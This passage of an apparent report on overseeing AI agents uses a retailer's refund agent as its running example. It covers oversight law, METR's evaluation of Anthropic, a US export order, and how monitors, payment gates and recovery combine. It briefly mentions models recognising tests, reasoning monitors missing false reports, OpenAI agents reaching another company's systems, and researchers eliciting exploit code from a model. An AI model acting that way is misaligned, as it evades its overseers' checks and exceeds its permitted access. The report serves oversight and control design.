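A contract clause also works more slowly than a gate. If the developer updates the model without the promised notice, the retailer may have a claim for compensation, but the bad refunds have already gone out. The retailer should therefore keep its own test for model changes, such as the one Chauvin and colleagues designed, even when the contract forbids unannounced changes.

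### What the laws require

Legislators can impose duties that a single customer could never negotiate. Four laws come up most often in discussions of AI oversight, and they reach different points:

| Law | Point it reaches | Sight | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system in operation | For the people overseeing the system | For the same people, who must be able to override and stop it |
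| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety plans, and serious incidents | For the state and the public | The state can fine the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's safety plans, and serious incidents | For the state and the public | The state can fine the developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer's practices, in a yearly audit from 2028 | For independent auditors | None for the auditor |

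Article 14 is the only one of the four that deals with systems in use. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. An agent that moves money would not be in a safe state if it stopped after marking an order as refunded but before sending the payment.

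Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Gardhouse and colleagues, citing a Council of the EU announcement of 29 June 2026, report that legislators delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 may not cover the refund agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent becomes high-risk through its role in a regulated product or its use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Screening job applicants falls in one of these areas, but refunding coffee machines probably doesn't. The same retailer could therefore have to provide a stop button for its hiring agent but not for its refund agent, even if both ran on the same model. The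 model's developer may have separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that agents widen the knowledge gaps between the company that makes the model, the one that builds a system on it and the one that uses the system. A duty to disclose doesn't fully close those gaps. If an improper refund results from a quirk in the model, a badly written summary in another firm's software and a vague line in a retailer's instructions, each company may honestly report that its own part passed its tests.

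The three American laws apply to the developer. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

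An incident report reaches the state after the harm, and a fine puts pressure on the developer's management but doesn't stop a running model. The laws also concern much larger harms than the retailer's. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The retailer loses $240,000 a year to unauthorised refunds, so these laws are unlikely to protect it from that loss.

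### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, but one outside organisation has already examined a developer in unusual depth. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore wanted evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

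Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and that they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training, benchmark scores of internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. A retailer deploying the models could not see any of this, and most of it describes models before release.

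METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is a benchmark index that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

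The pace of development matters for oversight because auditors review a developer's work at intervals. If a developer's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, a yearly audit has to cover as much progress as the developer used to make in about 23 months.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check its central conclusion for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the assessment discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power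 between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

Developers don't have to redact this much. In spring 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it explicitly notes otherwise.

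Outside access still revealed information the public couldn't have known. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a total above two described as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

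METR could publish that opinion, but it was there at Anthropic's invitation and could not compel the company to act on it. The decision about the threshold remained with Anthropic. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR's reports, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

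### The order of June 2026

The US government had the power to compel Anthropic, and used it three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The order banned access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

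Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that American users lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited two provisions in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations permits a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

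Both grounds are open to doubt. The second concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Under three earlier Commerce Department opinions, which Mayer Brown says industry has relied on widely, remote use of software is not an export.

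The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of the original model's answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the export rules exclude compiled software from the same provision even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from compiled software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

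#### How the order ended

On 26 June the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

In between, Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The company says that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government could cut off access within hours, but it needed the developer's engineers to fix the fault.

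It is less clear that the fault justified the order. Anthropic reports that older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not detail its concern in its letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

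A retailer whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have had no model for about 18 days, during which it would normally issue about 6,000 refunds. If each claim took a clerk five minutes, processing them would have taken 500 hours of staff time. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a retailer that had already tested its agent on one of them could have switched the same evening.

The state can also make a request instead of issuing an order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Such a request is quicker to arrange and easier to adjust than a licence requirement, but a developer can refuse it, and customers have no published rule to help them predict the next one.

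### Whether oversight may depend on the developer

METR's access and the June order support opposite answers on whether oversight should rely on developers' cooperation. The case for cooperation is partly practical, because the developer has the weights, the training records and the people who understand them. METR learned more by invitation in eleven weeks than any American state can yet demand. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because details that would let the public check METR's estimate might help a less careful company catch up. And officials who know too little can use compulsion wrongly. If Anthropic's account is right, the June order took two models from every customer because of an ability that weaker models also had.

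The case against begins with the terms of the cooperation, under which Anthropic chose what METR could publish and withdrew one of its topics. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public during those months. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic and had received and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. None of this makes the findings wrong, but an evaluator that depends on companies for future access has a reason to soften its criticism. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report.

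Lim finds a similar disagreement among people who write about deployers. Some argue that a company should not count a control as evidence of safety unless it can verify that the control is running. Taken strictly, this would keep most rented models out of banks and payment systems. Others argue that the only lasting answer is to own the model and the computers, because any vendor or government can revoke access. The June order supports this position well, but very few retailers, and not many countries, could afford to follow it. Lim sets out a third position, bounded control, because neither of the others is workable soon enough for many countries.

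Bounded control is a reasonable choice for refunds. The retailer can test its own gate by sending it forbidden requests, and the gate keeps working whatever the developer says or leaves out. The retailer has to trust the developer about the training data, but a mistake there costs it a limited amount of money, and it can prevent most of that loss at the point of payment.

The argument is weaker for dangers that arise inside the developer's own company, where no customer's controls apply. OpenAI's experimental agents reached another company's systems before any customer had used the agents. In such cases, the alternatives to relying on the developer's goodwill are an auditor with a legal right of entry or a state that can both see the danger and act on it. A legal right of entry would not settle who decides what the auditor examines and what the public may read. If developers can redact the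 Illinois audits as freely as Anthropic redacted METR's report, everyone except the auditors will have to take the verdict on trust.

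## Comparing the points and choosing a combination

The retailer has no say in who audits the developer, but it can decide where to put its own checks. The table below compares the points from training data to withdrawal. Speed is how soon a change made at a point takes effect. Reversibility is how much of the harm from a bad refund someone acting at that point can still prevent or undo. Ratings marked with an asterisk are based on judgement. The others are based on published measurements, none of which were taken on a refund agent.

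| Point | Observability | Controllability | Speed | Reversibility | Who holds access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low: harmful data has passed screening | Medium*: easy to delete, effect uncertain | Low*: weeks to months | High*: no refund exists yet | Developer |
| Training | Medium*: outputs and scores readable | Medium: lessons carry over unevenly | Low*: days to months | High*: earlier checkpoints remain | Developer |
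| Tests and release | Medium: models show signs of recognising tests | Low*: release, delay or refuse | Medium*: days | High*, unless the weights are public | Developer; state by order |
| Standing instructions | Medium*: wording clear, effect needs testing | Medium: fewer unsafe calls, but unevenly | High*: next request | High*: next refund not begun | Retailer |
| Activations | Medium: good just before a call, weak earlier | Medium: works at once, often wears off | High: under a tenth of a second to read | High*: nothing sent yet | Whoever runs the model |
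| Written reasoning | Medium: good on plans, poor on false reports | Medium*: discard and start again | Medium: half a minute to check | High*: nothing paid yet | Developer; retailer if shown |
| Tool call | Medium*: exact action, unverified story | High*: can refuse any call | High: under a millisecond for fixed rules | High*: nothing paid yet | Retailer, if calls pass through its server |
| Payment on hold | Medium*: amount, account, past orders | High*: cancellation | Medium*: minutes, or until a clerk is free | Medium*: the money, not the message | Retailer |
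| Log | High*: full record of actions | Low*: next version only | Low*: days to weeks | Low*: money already paid | Retailer |
| Withdrawal | Low*: shows only whether the agent runs | Low*: on or off | High*: minutes, if rehearsed | Low*: only refunds still on hold | Retailer, developer, state |

No point gets a high rating in every column. The tool call comes closest, with a lower rating only for observability. A retailer that rents its model can act alone at only five of the ten points: the instructions, the tool call, the held payment, the log and withdrawal.

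To compare combinations, the retailer needs to know how detection, prevention and recovery work together. Adding up the ratings in a row would be a mistake, because even a complete log doesn't bring back money that has left the bank.

### What each part is worth

Let d be the share of losses that a monitor detects, whether before or after payment. Let s be the share of detected losses that someone stops before commitment, and r the share of the later ones that the retailer recovers. Out of each dollar at risk, the retailer saves ds by stopping payments and d(1 − s)r by getting money back. What it still loses is

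remaining share of loss = 1 − d(s + (1 − s)r)

With s at zero, the saving is d × r, which is Manheim and Homewood's product with coverage counted as part of detection. Applied to the retailer's $20,000 a month, the formula gives:

| Arrangement | d | s | r | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads the log after payment | 0.90 | 0 | 0.3 | $14,600 |
| Better monitor on the same log | 0.99 | 0 | 0.3 | $14,060 |
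| First monitor with an authority gate | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.3 | $2,630 |
| Better monitor with the gate | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.3 | $893 |

The better monitor misses one bad refund in a hundred instead of ten, but it saves only $540 when used with the log. The retailer reads the log after it has paid, and it never recovers 70 per cent of the money from the bad refunds it finds. The gate saves $11,970 without any improvement in detection. It also raises the value of each extra percentage point of d from $60 to $193 a month.

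An s of 0.95 is hard to reach. In the earlier count of 60 flagged refunds, the retailer stopped 36, so s was 0.6. With d at 0.9, the loss would be $7,040. If flagged refunds go out automatically after an hour and a clerk is on duty only a quarter of the time, s drops to about 0.25 and the loss rises to $11,450.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the gate delays 990 honest customers a month, its advantage over the log disappears once each delay costs the retailer more than about $12.

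### When a log is enough

The case for the gate depends on how much money the retailer can recover later. Subtracting one arrangement from the other shows that the gate saves $20,000 × ds(1 − r), or $17,100 × (1 − r) with d at 0.9 and s at 0.95:

| Share recovered, r | Log only | With the gate | Saved by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $2,900 | $17,100 |
| 0.3 | $14,600 | $2,630 | $11,970 |
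| 0.5 | $11,000 | $2,450 | $8,550 |
| 0.9 | $3,800 | $2,090 | $1,710 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

If the gate costs $3,000 a month, including the cost of the delays it causes, it pays for itself as long as r is below about 0.82. Above that, the log is enough. A retailer might raise r past that point by paying refunds as store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it.

Recovering cash is usually much harder. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. It found that 56 per cent of the organisations recovered nothing, 29 per cent recovered part of their losses and 15 per cent recovered everything. If the partial recoveries averaged half, the mean recovery would be 29.5 per cent, close to the 0.3 used here. Whatever the partial recoveries were, the mean must lie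 between 15 and 44 per cent, so with the log alone the retailer would still lose $12,080 to $17,300.

These are shares of organisations, not of money, so a few large unrecovered losses could make the share of money recovered lower. Employers also know who their staff are, whereas a refund fraudster may have used a false name. The retailer should use its own recovery records as soon as it has enough.

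Public auditors take a similar view of government payments. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, told the US Congress that prevention is generally the most cost-efficient use of resources because it avoids "pay-and-chase". Agencies can, for example, check for ineligible recipients using the Treasury's Do Not Pay system. According to the Treasury, the first year of access to full federal death records brought net benefits of $109 million. Matching names against death records doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions, but agencies have to do it before they pay.

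### When one correction disturbs another

The formula assumes that each part keeps working as before when the retailer adds another. In practice the parts can interfere with each other because, as Amo Alonso and Pavone write, the target a slow loop sets is a disturbance to the fast loop inside it.

Suppose the agent approves 60 per cent of borderline claims and the retailer wants 50. The developer adds a fixed push to the activations, which lowers the rate by 10 points. The manager, still reading last week's log, adds an instruction that lowers it by another 10. The agent now approves 40 per cent, and honest customers lose money, although each correction worked when tested alone. Steering that adds nothing inside a permitted band would have done less damage.

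Engineers handle this with cascaded control. They tune the fast loop first, then let the slow loop change the fast loop's target gradually enough for the fast loop to settle. Amo Alonso and Pavone know of no use of cascaded control in generative models yet. But the retailer can follow a cruder version of the rule by changing one thing at a time and judging each change only on refunds the agent handled after it.

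A fast control can also hide a fault from a slow one. With the gate in place, 14 or 15 of the 100 bad refunds still go out each month. If the agent starts proposing 300 bad refunds, about 43 go out. An extra 29 payments among 10,000 are much easier to overlook than 200 extra bad proposals, so the retailer's stability checks should count the refunds the agent proposes as well as those the payment software pays.

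### Monitors that miss the same cases

Adding a second monitor looks like an easy way to raise d. If each of two monitors misses 10 of the 100 bad refunds and their errors are independent, both miss the same refund in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of cases. If they always miss the same refunds, they still miss 10 together, and the second monitor adds nothing. For monitors with equal miss rates m, the cases in between follow

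share missed by both = m² + φm(1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses, 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With the gate in place, the retailer's losses would be:

| Relation between the two monitors | Bad refunds missed by both | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (φ = 0) | 1 | $893 |
| Partly dependent (φ = 0.43) | About 5 | $1,640 |
| Fully dependent (φ = 1) | 10 | $2,630 |

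The second monitor is therefore worth anything from nothing to $1,737 a month, and its own detection rate doesn't reveal which.

The middle row uses a correlation of 0.43, measured in Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. The study tested checks on agents' actions, including 560 actions that a good check should have blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of these. They both missed the same 5.2 per cent, almost five times the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The 0.43 is the median across six pairs of judges, counting a referral to a person as a miss.

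Combining different kinds of check worked much better. A program of fixed rules missed 13.4 per cent of the 560 actions and one of the judges missed 10.5 per cent, but only 1.3 per cent got past both, about as many as would be expected if their misses were independent. Using a second judge from another company did not have this effect. A DeepSeek model tended to miss the same cases as the OpenAI and Anthropic judges, about as much as the Anthropic models tended to miss the same cases as each other.

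Fixed rules can add only so much. They missed 52.9 per cent of actions in a field they did not target, such as cloud identity and software deployment. On another team's collection of risky commands, the overlap between rules and judges was roughly midway between none and complete. Yang found no significant correlation between the rules and the judges in the main data, but the samples were too small to establish independence. The tests also did not include attackers who adapted to the checks, and a fraudster who learns the retailer's rules can look for a claim that passes both the rules and the judges.

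#### Why monitors fail together

Shared origins are one possible cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. The paper argues that the problem is worse when models from one source write, defend and test software. The retailer would run this risk if it used the same model to issue refunds and to check them.

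Hard cases can make monitors' errors overlap even when the monitors have no common origin. Suppose 90 of the 100 bad refunds are plain cases, of which each monitor misses 5 per cent, and 10 involve expertly forged receipts, of which each misses 55 per cent. Each monitor misses 10 in all. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss the same 0.05² × 90 + 0.55² × 10, or about 3.3, instead of the 1 expected if their errors were independent across all 100. Yang estimates that difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the judges' overlap, depending on the method, so we can't tell from the data how much had other causes.

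In either case, the retailer should give the second monitor different evidence, such as the carrier's delivery record.

#### Choosing the second monitor

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much shared failures can weaken a combination of safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are fully dependent. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the others.

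In the refund example, a second monitor that misses 30 of the 100 bad refunds, independently of the first, leaves three that both miss. A second monitor that misses 10, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.43 with the first's, leaves about five. The weaker monitor is the better choice, and would remain so until it missed nearly half of the bad refunds.

An improvement in one monitor can be equally misleading, because it may not improve the combination. In Yang's tests, an extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule program's misses from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but caught no further actions that any team of three judges had missed. The retailer should therefore test a new monitor on the bad refunds that its current arrangement lets through.

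It should also decide what counts as a catch. One judge in Yang's study answered "review" for 47 of the 560 bad actions. It missed 1.4 per cent of them if those referrals count as catches and 9.8 per cent if they don't. In the loss formula, a referral counts towards d, but towards s only if somebody answers it before the payment goes out.

### The order of choice

For the refund agent, the figures support this order:

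1. Find the commitment. Here the confirmation message can commit the retailer before the payment does, so the software should send it after the check.
2. Secure a way to act before the commitment. This could be a gate, a longer hold or a spending limit. If payments are instant and nobody can delay them, the retailer can take the refund tool away from the agent for large amounts.
3. Improve the signal, preferably with evidence that the existing monitor lacks.
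4. Plan for what gets through, by keeping records for recovery and setting money aside.

Starting from the log-only monitor and its loss of $14,600, the steps bring these savings:

| Change | Saving | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Add the gate (s from 0 to 0.95) | $11,970 | $2,630 |
| Improve detection (d from 0.90 to 0.99) | $1,737 | $893 |
| Improve recovery (r from 0.3 to 0.5) | $198 | $695 |

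The final loss would be the same in any order, but the order matters because the retailer may run out of money or staff time halfway. If it stops after improving only the monitor, it still loses $14,060 a month.

Planning for what gets through is harder than the small final saving suggests. With the first monitor and the gate, $2,000 of the remaining $2,630 comes from refunds that nobody detected, so no recovery procedure will reach them. The retailer can learn about them only by checking refunds that the monitor passed. If 10 of the 8,920 unflagged refunds are bad, an auditor has to read about 2,300 chosen at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, so an audit of 100 that finds none gives almost no information about d.

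#### When another order is better

If harm is easy to reverse, recovery can take priority over the gate. With store credit and r at 0.9, the gate saves only $1,710 a month, so better records and faster cancellation may be the cheaper investment. Urgency can also justify paying before checking. GAO's *Combating Fraud* lists controls to collect overpayments as an effective practice when the need to pay quickly makes prior checks difficult. The Small Business Administration used a rule-based tool to screen pandemic emergency loans that the US government had already issued to businesses before September 2020. Thomas reports that the tool identified $4.7 billion in loans to ineligible recipients or for unauthorised uses. Identifying these loans doesn't recover the money, so paying first makes sense only if the speed is worth the expected loss.

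Overseers have to detect slow harm before they can intervene, because there may be no single action to stop. Suppose the agent approves 90 per cent of honest claims from one district and 86 per cent from another. Each refusal may look reasonable, and a gate that checks claims one at a time has no rule for catching the difference. Overseers can look for such patterns in the slower loop described in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where they study aggregate data over days or weeks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the four-point gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the retailer needs about 1,030 honest claims from each district. After finding the gap, it can look for the cause, correct the agent and reopen the refused claims.
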